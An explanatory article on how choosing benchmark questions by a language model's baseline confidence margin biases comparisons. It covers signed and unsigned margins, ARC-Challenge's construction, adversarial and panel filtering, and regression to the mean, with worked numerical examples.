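# Choosing benchmark questions by a model's baseline confidence: how hard subsets can bias comparisons of language models

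## What is a confidence margin, and how is it used to pick hard questions?

A confidence margin measures how strongly a language model favours one answer to a multiple-choice question over the nearest competing answer. People who test language models sometimes use it to make a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with an answer key) harder. They run a model on the whole benchmark, rank the questions by margin and keep only those with the smallest margins. A hard subset is any part of a benchmark kept because a model, or a panel of models, did badly or had low confidence on it. Selecting questions by margin takes little effort, and nobody has to judge by hand which ones are difficult. However, it can bias a comparison that includes the model used for the ranking.

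Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new prompt makes the small open model Qwen3-4B better at science. The benchmark is ARC-Challenge, a science test introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), with 1,172 test questions. The evaluator runs the model with its usual prompt, records how much the model prefers the right answer to the best wrong one on each question, and keeps the quarter with the lowest values, 293 questions. The evaluator then runs the model on those 293 with the new prompt and compares the two scores on them. The example takes its baseline accuracy from *Contextual Utility of Quantization Moves in Extreme Low-Bit LLMs* (2026), which reports 85.32% for the model on the full test, or 1,000 questions right and 172 wrong.

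The baseline in such a comparison is the unmodified model, and the intervention is the change being tested. Here the intervention is a new prompt, but it could also be fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), quantization (storing the model's weights with fewer bits), activation steering (altering the model's internal values while it runs) or a different decoding method (the rule for turning the model's probabilities into text). The selecting model is the one whose answers or confidence are used to choose questions for the hard subset. In the example the baseline is also the selecting model, but the evaluator could have ranked the questions by another model's margins.

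### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) applied this to multiple-choice questions. They put each question and its four options in the prompt and told the model to reply with only a letter. They then took the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D at the end of the prompt and converted them into option probabilities.

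Evaluators usually work with the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability. It is 0 for an outcome that is certain, −0.69 for a probability of one half and −4.61 for one in a hundred. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. They also turn ratios into differences, so an option is twice as probable as another if its log-probability is 0.69 higher, and ten times as probable if it is 2.30 higher.

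Likelihood scoring takes the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. Sometimes the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each option separately as a continuation. This tends to lower the scores of long options, because each extra token adds a negative term, so evaluators often divide the score by length. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes how the group's testing software divides by the number of bytes. Alternatively, the prompt lists all the options, and the evaluator compares only the log-probabilities of their letters.

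A model can score much higher when it sees all the answer options together than when each option is scored separately. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC-Challenge when options were scored separately and 93% when it saw them all. Some questions make little sense without the alternatives. For example, whether a puppy has the greatest mass depends on which other animals are listed. Borchmann estimates that 31% of ARC-Challenge questions are like this, so a hard subset chosen by scoring options separately would probably contain many questions that are hard only because the model can't see the alternatives.

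The other method is to let the model write a response and have a program extract the answer letter. This is closer to ordinary use, but the extraction can fail. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes scores collapsing on ARC-Challenge after the prompt was changed to ask models to reason first. Their responses opened with words like "The" or "Let" instead of the answer letter the scoring rule required, so they counted as wrong whatever the models went on to conclude. Likelihood scoring needs no extraction, and Borchmann points out that it also gives meaningful results for models that have not yet learned to follow instructions.

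A prompt configuration is a combination of instruction wording, option order and answer format. No single configuration is the correct one, and scores differ between them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared several implementations of one popular benchmark, MMLU, and found that even the ranking of the models changed. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) put the same 3,679 questions to 12 models under 26 defensible configurations. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. A margin therefore depends on both the model and the configuration, and an evaluator who reports a hard subset without the configuration has not fully described how it was chosen.

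### Two margins and the questions they pick

"Lowest margin" can mean two things, and papers do not always make clear which. The signed margin uses the answer key:

signed margin = log p(correct option) − log p(strongest wrong option)

It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The unsigned margin ignores the key:

unsigned margin = log p(first choice) − log p(second choice)

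The unsigned margin is never negative. It equals the signed margin when the model answers correctly. When the model answers incorrectly, the correct option is at best its second choice, so the signed margin is at least as far below zero as the unsigned margin is above it.

Both reduce to a difference between two logits, because the sum in the softmax formula is the same for every option and cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses such a margin, between the right answer and a distracting wrong one, because interventions inside a model can shift probability towards irrelevant tokens, which disturbs a difference of probabilities more than a difference of logits.

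Six invented questions show how much the two margins can differ. Each has four options, and the probabilities come from one run of one model.

| Question | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options | Signed margin | Unsigned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03, 0.01 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
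| 4 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.08, 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15, 0.05 | −1.95 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.05, 0.02 | −3.40 | 2.89 |

An evaluator who keeps the two questions with the lowest signed margins gets questions 5 and 6, which are confident errors. The two lowest unsigned margins belong to questions 3 and 4, which are near-ties, one answered correctly and one incorrectly. Question 6 has the lowest signed margin but the highest unsigned margin. The two selections don't have to overlap, but they can if the model splits its probability almost evenly between two wrong options and gives the right one almost none.

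The baseline's score on the subset depends on whether questions are chosen by signed or unsigned margin. Every wrong answer has a negative signed margin, so it ranks below every right answer. For Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, the 293 questions with the lowest signed margins would include all 172 that the baseline got wrong and the 121 that it got right by the smallest margins, giving it a score of 41.3%. If the evaluator had kept 172 questions or fewer, the baseline would have scored zero, and no intervention could have done worse. Choosing by unsigned margin does not determine the baseline's score in advance.

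Small differences in how the margin is defined can also change which questions are selected. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses a "top margin", an unsigned margin in plain probabilities. Two leading options at 0.40 and 0.30 are closer on that scale than two at 0.50 and 0.38, but slightly further apart in log-probabilities. Margins can also be hard to measure because some commercial services return only the few most probable tokens. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured unsigned margins from the top five tokens and recorded a lower bound when fewer than two option letters appeared among them, which happened in 261 of 12,672 samples. If the margin is signed and the correct letter is missing from the returned tokens, the evaluator knows only that the margin is below some negative number.

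Answers change most easily on near-ties. In the table, moving 0.02 of probability from the correct option to its rival turns question 3 from right to wrong but barely affects question 6. A question whose answer changes between two runs is a flip, whether it goes from right to wrong, from wrong to right or from one wrong option to another. Dutta and colleagues use the term only for changes between right and wrong. They compared models before and after quantization and found that answers changed most often where the top margin was low. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found the same pattern after rotating the order of the options without changing the model. The study tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. In the median case, a question that flipped had a closer pair of leading options than one that did not about 85% of the time.

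### Why evaluators want the low end

The usual complaint about full benchmarks is that most of their questions have become too easy. Song and Park found that three models with fewer than ten billion parameters already gave their preferred answer a probability close to 1 on most ARC questions. Suppose a model scores 93% on ARC-Challenge, with about 82 questions wrong, and an intervention corrects 20 of its wrong answers but makes 12 of its right answers wrong. The net gain is 8 questions, or 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends nearly one point on either side, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the gain from zero. Using a test with fewer easy questions could make the difference larger and easier to see. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, kept the 100 questions on which a group of models had the lowest accuracy, and describes this as "a standard move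 in benchmark design".

The compute an evaluation needs is a separate problem. Scoring a single-letter answer takes little, a long chain of reasoning takes more, and an agent that works through a programming task over many steps can take a great deal. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) addresses this problem, and its evaluations use past runs to choose the tasks and later runs to score them.

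Chang and Yasin (2025), in *Fusion Steering*, cite both limited computing power and difficulty as reasons for testing on a subset. They ran a baseline model on 500 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and tested activation steering only on the 260 that an automatic grader marked incorrect. Their method needed five tuning trials per question and configuration, so leaving out the other 240 questions saved 1,200 trials per configuration. They selected questions by failure rather than by margin, but this lowered the baseline's score much as selecting for small signed margins would. The baseline scored 0% on the subset under the same grading, against 13.1% for the best steered version. The steering also used internal values recorded while the model read the correct answer, so selection is far from the only possible explanation for the gap.

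There is also a scientific reason to look for an effect where it could occur. *Rewriting History* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes a model's behaviour, recommends testing only on items where the model shows the behaviour in question, since the rest may have no bearing on the hypothesis. That seems reasonable, because a method meant to help a model when it is unsure should do little for questions it already answers with near certainty.

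Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*. Their steering method raised the accuracy of a small Llama model by 2.6 points over all questions from four benchmarks, by 6.7 points on the least confident quarter and by 14.4 points on the least confident twentieth. They expected this, because pushing a model towards more confident states should correct errors made with low confidence and may entrench those made with high confidence. But the three rival methods, which work differently, also gained far more on low-confidence questions. One gained 0.7 points overall and 8.5 on the least confident twentieth. Perhaps low-confidence answers are easier to improve. But if the confidence scores came from the baseline run itself, some of the rise in gains could come from the way the questions were sorted.

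The same doubt applies to the evaluator with the 293 science questions. The baseline's 41.3% comes from the same run that selected the questions, while the new prompt's score comes from a separate run. The selection was more likely to include questions on which the usual prompt happened to push the model below its normal level. On a fresh measurement some of those questions would look easier, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean. Running the baseline again does not provide a fresh measurement because, as Li and Ni (2026) note in *Measured or Real?*, the same prompt returns identical answers when scoring is deterministic.

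## How have hard subsets of benchmarks been built?

ARC-Challenge, the test in the opening example, is a hard subset containing only questions that two simple programs both answered incorrectly. Most later methods also discard questions that some program or model answers correctly. They differ in which programs or models they use to filter the questions, and in whether those same models are later evaluated on the ones that remain.

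### ARC-Challenge and its two solvers

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected 7,787 science questions written for school exams, mostly for pupils aged 8 to 13. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* says they split the collection because research tends to drift towards small improvements in simple algorithms when those algorithms can answer much of a test.

To build ARC's Challenge set, its creators ran two algorithms, or solvers, on every question. The retrieval solver joined the question to each option in turn, sent the result to a search engine over a large body of web text, and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. The word co-occurrence solver used the same text to choose the option whose words appeared near the question's words most often relative to chance. A question entered the Challenge set only if both solvers got it wrong. That left 2,590 questions,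 1,172 of them in the test portion. The other 5,197 became ARC-Easy.

For example, a question about what a barometer measures went into ARC-Easy because many web sentences link barometers to air pressure. A question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it (luster) went into the Challenge set because no web sentence gave the answer and "mineral" appeared unusually often near the wrong option "hardness".

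The table of results then included both solvers and a second version of the retrieval solver, which searched a different body of text and had not been used to select the questions.

| Solver | Challenge test set | Easy test set | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, original text (selected the questions) | 1.02% | 74.48% | 50% |
| Retrieval, different text | 20.26% | 62.55% | 49% |
| Random guessing | 25.02% | 25.02% | 25% |

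The last column averages the two published scores, weighted by the number of questions. The two versions score about equally well over the whole test but differ by 19 points on the Challenge questions. Almost all of that gap exists because the original version helped choose those questions. It scored above zero on them only because a few ties earned partial credit. According to a footnote to the results, defining the dataset affected the scores of the solvers used to select the questions.

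The selection also seems to have affected programs similar to the solvers used to select the questions. The second retrieval version scored below chance, probably because both bodies of text supported some wrong options. The more advanced systems tested in 2018 scored between 24% and 27%, none of them significantly better than guessing. The researchers attributed this partly to nearly all of these systems starting with a simple retrieval step.

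Language models now answer most of the Challenge set correctly. Borchmann reported a score of 93% for Llama 3.1 70B in 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 probably make even fewer errors. An evaluator who wants hard questions for a current model therefore has to filter ARC-Challenge again. Developers of smaller models still use the test. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes three versions of it, one translated into Italian.

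### Adversarial filtering

The ARC researchers ran fixed solvers once. In adversarial filtering, the builders instead train a model on the dataset, change the dataset wherever the model succeeds, and repeat. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes filters that remove whole items from filters that keep the item and replace the wrong answers a model can detect.

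Rowan Zellers and colleagues built SWAG, released in 2018, by replacing easy wrong answers with harder ones. Each question describes a scene and offers four possible next sentences. The correct one came from a real video caption, and a language model wrote a large supply of wrong ones. The researchers trained classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from machine-written ones, then applied them to the rest. When the classifiers easily spotted a wrong ending, the researchers replaced it with one that was harder to detect. They then split the data again and repeated the process.

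Within months, a new language model called BERT came close to human scores on SWAG. The same group released HellaSwag in 2019, using a better model to write the wrong endings and BERT as the classifier to choose among them. HellaSwag was hard for BERT partly because of this selection.

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes items instead. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it for WinoGrande, a collection of puzzles about what a pronoun or blank refers to. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, set out the algorithm in full:

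1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers, called features.
2. Split the items at random into a training portion and a held-out portion. Train a simple linear classifier on the features of the first and have it predict the answers in the second.
3. Repeat the split many times, so that each item collects predictions from classifiers that did not train on it.
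4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of those predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided their scores reach a set threshold.
6. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Suppose an item falls into the held-out portion 20 times and the classifiers get it right 18 times. Its predictability score is 0.90, so with a threshold of 0.75 it is a candidate for deletion. The idea is that a simple classifier should not be able to answer a question that requires reasoning. If it can, some accidental pattern in the wording probably gives the answer away.

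Le Bras and colleagues tried AFLite on SNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Filtering cut the training set from 550,000 items to 182,000, and the best model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. Filtering against a particular model can also change the ranking of other models. However, AFLite's score averages many predictions from separately trained classifiers, whereas a confidence margin usually comes from a single run of one model.

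### Panels of language models

Several newer filters first test the questions on a panel of language models. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU benchmark, dropped questions that too many models on its panel answered correctly, and a later review removed more. According to Li, models descended from Llama 2 made up half of the panel.

In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) applied a panel of seven large open models to ARC itself. They chose models from different organisations, hoping that different training data would limit the bias towards any one of them. Their method removes a question as easy if all seven models answer it correctly with a confidence above 0.8, although it keeps a random tenth of the easy questions. It removes a question as contaminated if all seven still answer correctly with that confidence when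 given only the answer options, since this suggests that the question was in their training data. It also randomly removes half of each group of questions with very similar wording and meaning.

The filtering started with 3,530 questions, which are the four-option questions in the combined ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge test sets, going by the count in *MIRA* (2026). Of these, 64.4% were classed as easy, 3.5% as contaminated and 12.6% as similar, with some overlap, and 1,097 questions remained. The filter removed 73% of ARC-Easy and 60% of ARC-Challenge. In ARC-Challenge, 55.1% of questions were easy for all seven models, so the 2018 division no longer separated easy questions from hard ones very well.

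Gupta and colleagues list scores before and after filtering for eleven models, including six of the seven used to select the questions. A question is deleted as easy only if all seven answer it correctly, which limits the bias from this overlap. Deleting it removes one correct answer from each of their totals, so this step leaves the differences between those totals unchanged. A model outside the seven may have got some of the deleted questions wrong and would then lose fewer correct answers.

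*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), on a Chinese system of fortune-telling, follows a similar policy. Its test began with 3,000 questions that six models had already answered, and 508 were then removed. All six models had answered 477 of the removed questions correctly, so those questions could not help distinguish between the models. The paper adds that its measures of difficulty depend on this small panel.

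Other panels select directly for failure. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LingLanMedBench*, tested 14 models on 25,620 questions and tasks about traditional Chinese medicine and gave each item a difficulty score:

D = (1 − μ) + 0.5σ

Here μ is the mean score of the 14 models on the item, and σ measures how much their scores differ. LingLanMedBench-Hard consists of the 400 items with the highest D in each of 13 subtasks, or 5,200 items in total.

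The paper calls σ the variance, although the symbol usually stands for the standard deviation, and the two can rank questions differently. For a question marked only right or wrong, the variance is μ(1 − μ), and D becomes 1 − 0.5μ − 0.5μ². This falls as μ rises, so if the calculation used the variance, the ranking is the same as ranking by average score alone. If it used the standard deviation, a question that one model in 14 gets right has a D of about 1.06, higher than the 1.00 for a question that none gets right. The formula would then rank questions that separate the models higher, which may be the purpose of the second term.

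The results on the hard subset come from the same 14 models. The best overall score is 31.9, down from 51.1 on the full benchmark. Some drop was inevitable, because the subset consists of the items on which these models together did worst.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used a panel of models to screen questions while people were still writing them. For each of 30 languages, three linguists wrote sentences meant to make a model misjudge whether the grammar was correct. A web tool tested each sentence on five models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of them got it wrong. The other two linguists then checked it without seeing which models had misjudged it, and about 83% of candidates passed. This left 110 to 140 sentences per language, from which the builders chose the 50 grammatical and 50 ungrammatical sentences that the most models had misjudged, with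 small adjustments for sentence length.

Burkert and colleagues kept the strongest models on their leaderboard off the panel so that the test would not be tuned to those models' particular weaknesses, although they used two of them to break ties. The five panel models are also on the leaderboard, near the bottom for grammar, and the researchers warn readers to take the selection into account when reading these models' scores.

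In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. They built 2,092 pairs of answers, each with one sound answer and one containing a planted error. Their "Hard-Empirical" subset consists of the 245 pairs that at least one of the seven judges under comparison got wrong. They warn that this subset is "by construction biased toward items the present judges find difficult". Because one judge's error was enough to include a pair, the stronger judges still got many of the pairs right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.7% on the subset.

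As a check, Li and colleagues made another 139 difficult pairs without using the judges' errors. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro add a minor flaw to the good answer and some true statements to the bad one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.3% on these, so a set can be made harder without selecting pairs by the judges' errors. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the seven judges, so the second set is not entirely independent of them.

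### People and fixed rules

A question that every model gets wrong may be difficult, but it may also be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Some builders therefore use a panel of models only to choose which questions people should review. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, began with 2,200 machine-generated candidates. The 1,013 that at most two of four models answered correctly went to manual review. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over rules, also combined automated filtering with several rounds of human validation. The aim was a small set that would make experiments cheaper as well as harder.

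A hard subset can also be chosen without using any model's answers. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests models that check medical reasoning step by step, has a hard subset of 700 samples whose errors were scored by a rule as low in severity. Nine leading models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test, and one did not drop at all. The rule cannot pick out samples that a model merely happened to answer wrongly, but it may not be very good at finding hard samples either. According to the paper, nobody has independently validated the severity score as a measure of how subtle an error is.

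An evaluator who wants a smaller test, but not necessarily a harder one, can use a simpler method. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) describes selecting 256 ARC-Challenge questions by hashing each question's identifier and sorting by the hash, so neither the answer key nor a model influenced the choice.

### Selection by the model under test

The remaining rules are closest to the opening example because they select questions using the baseline's own outputs. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to solve problems they currently fail, counts a problem as hard if all 16 answers sampled from the untrained model are wrong. Because sampled answers vary, a problem that the model solves one time in ten would count as hard 90% of the time if only one answer were sampled, but only about 19% of the time with 16.

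Each model gets its own hard set under this rule. On the MATH benchmark, the set has 1,991 problems for Qwen3-8B and 4,046 for OLMo-2-7B. The researchers compare a trained model only with the hard set of its starting model, which had no successes on that set. For evaluation, they also keep a slice of the benchmark's test questions that does not overlap with the hard set.

*Answer Self-Consistency with Margin-Triggered Question Re-Arbitration* (2026), an entry in a contest for video language models, also ranks questions by a margin, but it counts votes instead of comparing log-probabilities. Its system answers each question about a video several times, and the margin is the number of votes for the most popular answer minus the number for the runner-up. The most popular answer was right 39.4% of the time on questions with a margin of 0 or 1, compared with 81.0% on questions with a margin of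 5 or more. The system uses low margins to choose which questions to re-examine, not to build a harder test.

The opening example ranks ARC-Challenge questions by one baseline's margin and keeps those with the smallest margins. Published cases of this exact procedure appear to be rare or absent. Liu, Hou and colleagues used a similar method in their steering experiments, selecting the least confident quarter and twentieth of questions, but they pooled questions from four benchmarks. Evaluators may use the procedure without publishing it, but there is no good evidence that it is common, and there is no customary subset size.

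The table sorts the rules by who selects the questions and what the selection depends on.

| Who selects | Test or subset | Selects on | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared model | ARC-Challenge in the opening example | Confidence | Keep the quarter with the lowest signed margins |
| Compared model | SimpleQA subset of Chang and Yasin | Errors | Keep the questions the baseline got wrong |
| Compared model | Hard sets from MATH and GSM8K | Repeated samples | Keep problems with 16 wrong answers out of 16 |
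| Compared model | Low-margin video questions | Repeated samples | Examine again if the vote is close |
| Outside programs | ARC-Challenge | Errors | Keep questions that both solvers failed |
| Outside models | SWAG, HellaSwag | Detectable wrong answers | Replace wrong endings that a classifier spots |
| Outside models | WinoGrande (AFLite) | Repeated predictions | Delete the most predictable items |
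| Panel | SMART-filtered ARC | Correct answers and confidence | Delete most questions that all seven models get right with confidence; also thin out contaminated and similar ones |
| Panel | Fortune-telling test | Correct answers | Delete first what all six models get right |
| Panel | LingLanMedBench-Hard | Average score and spread | Keep the 400 highest difficulty scores per subtask |
| Panel | Hard-Empirical | Errors | Keep pairs that at least one of seven judges got wrong |
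| Panel and humans | MMLU-Pro | Correct answers | Drop what too many models get right, then review |
| Panel and humans | M-GATE grammar task | Errors | Keep valid sentences that fooled the most models |
| Panel and humans | ARCH-B | Errors | Review what at most two of four models get right |
| Automated filter and humans | DeonticBench hard set | Filter result, then human judgement | Keep what people validate |
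| Fixed rule | MedPRMBench hard subset | Severity of the error | Keep samples with low severity scores |

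## Why do the selected questions look easier when they are measured again?

Many questions in a hard subset have low margins partly because of chance effects of the prompt, such as an unfamiliar phrase. A different prompt has different chance effects, and these no longer mostly lower the margins. The subset's average margin therefore rises, and the same model answers more of the questions correctly.

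### Stable value and noise

The derivation starts by splitting each margin in two:

measured margin = stable value + noise

The stable value is a question's average margin over all the prompt configurations the evaluator would accept. The noise is the difference between that average and the margin under the configuration actually used. Li and Ni apply the same split to other numbers computed from trained models, such as the difficulty of a training example.

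Let τ² be the variance of the stable values across questions and σ² the variance of the noise. The reliability r is the share of the total variance that comes from the stable values:

r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If r is 1, a second measurement reproduces every difference between questions. If r is 0, the differences are all noise.

Suppose the margins on a benchmark average 2, with a total variance of 4 and a reliability of 0.65. The stable values then have a variance of 2.6 and the noise a variance of 1.4. One question has a measured margin of −1.5. Its stable value could be 0, with noise of −1.5, or −3, with noise of +1.5. The two amounts of noise are equally common. But if the stable values follow a normal distribution, about 57 times as many questions have stable values near 0 as near −3. A measured margin this low is therefore much more often below the question's stable value than above it.

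If the noise is also normal, the best estimate of the stable value for a question with measured margin x, on a benchmark with average margin μ, is

expected stable value = μ + r(x − μ)

The multiplier is the slope of the line that predicts stable values from measured margins. This slope equals the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the measured margins. The covariance is τ² because the noise is unrelated to the stable value, and the variance is τ² + σ², so the slope is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is r.

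A second measurement adds new noise to the same stable value. The new noise averages zero, so the formula also predicts the second margin. Because the formula is linear, it also holds for the average of a group. If a group's first margins average d below the benchmark's mean, its second margins are expected to average r × d below it. The group's average margin is therefore expected to rise by (1 − r) × d without any change in the model.

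### A worked example

Suppose the signed margins on the same benchmark have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so the model gets about 84% of the questions right, close to Qwen3-4B's 85% on ARC-Challenge. The reliability of 0.65 is the highest that Li and Ni found for question difficulty under a single prompt configuration on ARC-Easy, although they measured whether answers were right or wrong, not margins. The evaluator keeps the 10% of questions with the lowest signed margins.

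1. The lowest tenth of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the cut-off is 2 − 1.28 × 2 = −0.56. Every selected margin is negative, and the model's accuracy on the subset is 0%.
2. The average of that tenth lies 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. This is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, 0.1755, divided by the share kept, 0.10. So d is 3.51, and the average selected margin is 2 − 3.51 = −1.51.
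3. On a second measurement the group lies on average 0.65 × 3.51 = 2.28 below the mean. Its expected average margin is −0.28.
4. A question first measured at x has a second margin with mean 2 + 0.65(x − 2) and standard deviation 2 × √(1 − 0.65²) = 1.52. The chance that this margin is above zero is 59% for a question right at the cut-off and 21% for one first measured at −3. Averaged over all the selected questions, it is about 43%.

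For ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, the subset would contain 117. The model would get none of them right the first time and about 51 the second time. The first average of −1.51 is the sum of a stable part of −0.28 and a noise part of −1.23, and only the stable part carries over to the second measurement.

Accuracy on the full benchmark stays at 84%. The second time, the model correctly answers about half of the questions it first got wrong (8% of the benchmark) and misses an equal number that it first got right. A subset with the lowest signed margins includes questions that can change from wrong to right but leaves out those that will change from right to wrong.

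The next table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities and subset sizes. Each cell gives the accuracy on the subset, with the average margin in brackets.

| | Lowest 5% kept | Lowest 10% kept | Lowest 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 0% (−2.13) | 0% (−1.51) | 37% (−0.54) |
| Second, r = 0.90 | 5% (−1.71) | 15% (−1.16) | 43% (−0.29) |
| Second, r = 0.80 | 16% (−1.30) | 28% (−0.81) | 50% (−0.03) |
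| Second, r = 0.65 | 34% (−0.68) | 43% (−0.28) | 59% (0.35) |
| Second, r = 0.50 | 49% (−0.06) | 56% (0.25) | 66% (0.73) |

The average margin rises most in the smallest subset, because its questions lie furthest below the mean, but accuracy rises most in a subset of intermediate size. At a reliability of 0.65, accuracy rises by 34 points in the lowest 5% of questions, 43 points in the lowest 10% and 22 points in the lowest 25%. In the lowest 5%, many stable values are so far below zero that the answer stays wrong, while the lowest 25% includes questions the model answered correctly the first time. The rise is greatest, at about 51 points, when the evaluator keeps exactly the questions the model got wrong, here 16% of the benchmark, so selecting by failure is at least as risky as selecting by margin.

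### What the numbers assume

The calculation assumes that stable values and noise are both normally distributed, that the noise is equally large for every question, and that the model does not change. It also assumes that the second prompt does not make all questions easier or harder at once.

The effect occurs even if margins are not normally distributed, although the exact percentages assume that they are. *Regressive research* makes this point about psychology experiments in which researchers select participants after seeing the results. Real margins are probably not normally distributed. Song and Park found near-certain answers on most ARC questions, which suggests a long tail of very large margins, so a figure such as 43% is a rough estimate.

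The effect would probably be larger if some questions had noisier margins than others. Noisier margins reach extreme values more often, so these questions would be over-represented in the hard subset, and they also regress more. The reliability measured over the whole benchmark would then overstate the reliability of the hard subset. If the second prompt shifts the margin of every question, that shift adds to the regression. A real improvement adds to it too, so improvement and regression are hard to separate afterwards.

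### Near-ties move in both directions

Selecting questions by unsigned margin keeps near-ties, whether the model answered them correctly or not. For simplicity, suppose each question has only two options. The unsigned margin is then the absolute value of the signed margin, and the lowest 10% are the questions with signed margins between −0.41 and 0.41.

| | Lowest 10% by signed margin | Lowest 10% by unsigned margin |
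|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first measurement | 0% | 55% |
| Accuracy, second measurement | 43% | 68% |
| Questions going from wrong to right | 43% | 29% |
| Questions going from right to wrong | 0% | 16% |

The two subsets have almost the same number of flips, 43% of questions with signed margins and 45% with unsigned margins. With signed margins, all the flips are gains, so accuracy rises by 43 points. With unsigned margins, losses cancel more than half of the gains, and accuracy rises by 13 points.

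The remaining rise occurs because the model's average margin over the whole benchmark is positive. The selected margins average about zero, but the mean over all questions is 2, so the stable values of the near-ties average about 0.7. The size and direction of the shift therefore depend on the model's average margin. If that average were zero, the gains and losses would balance, and if it were negative, the model would do worse on its near-ties the second time.

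The rise is probably smaller with four options, because the two leading options may both be wrong. Noise can then switch the model's answer from one wrong option to the other while the correct option remains far behind.

Measured confidence also rises. In the two-option example, the average unsigned margin goes from about 0.2 to 1.35 because nearly any new noise moves a question away from an exact tie. An evaluator who reported confidence instead of accuracy would see a large increase, even though the model had not changed.

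### Where is the noise if the model is deterministic?

One objection is that if rerunning a prompt gives the same result, the reliability seems to be 1, so the scores should not regress toward the mean.

However, running a deterministic model again on the same prompt only reproduces that prompt's chance effects. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compare this kind of problem to flipping coins in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. If you flip many fair coins ten times each, a few will come up heads every time. Those coins will look as if they always land heads, and only new flips can show otherwise. For a deterministic model, the equivalent of a new flip is a different but equally acceptable prompt.

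Wording alone can change a margin substantially. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) scored the full text of each answer option. They then had another model paraphrase the options and scored each one by its most probable version. On an ARC-Easy question about an ecological relationship, their one-billion-parameter model gave the correct option, "parasite-host", a log-probability of −4.2 and the wrong option, "mutualism", −3.6, for a signed margin of −0.6. When the correct option was reworded as "parasitism", it scored −0.5 and the margin rose to +3.1. On another question, the correct option, "They slow down", had a margin of +1.7. When the options became "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the margin fell to −0.1 and the model's answer became wrong.

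These swings are probably larger than those from a single random rewording, because the method picks the best of up to six versions of each option and the published examples are ones where the answer flipped. The overall result is still close to what we would expect from the split into stable value and noise. The English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 72.3% to 70.4%, although many answers flipped in both directions. The wording of an option matters less when the model only has to give a letter, but the instructions and the order of the options can still change the margin.

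Evaluators partly decide what counts as noise. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025) describes a method from educational measurement that separates the sources of error in a test score. Its users first decide which conditions they would accept as interchangeable, for example which prompts and which raters. Under Li and Ni's practical rule for language models, instruction wording and option order count as noise, because they are normally left out when a score is reported and one reasonable choice could stand in for another. The number of solved examples in the prompt does not count as noise, because papers report it by name, as in "two-shot accuracy". Each such setting has its own stable values.

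The random seed used in training can be treated the same way. If the claim is about a training recipe, a second model trained with the same recipe but another seed would be an equally good example of it, so any difference between the two models' margins is noise. The seed adds no noise if the claim is only about one finished model, because the seed is then fixed.

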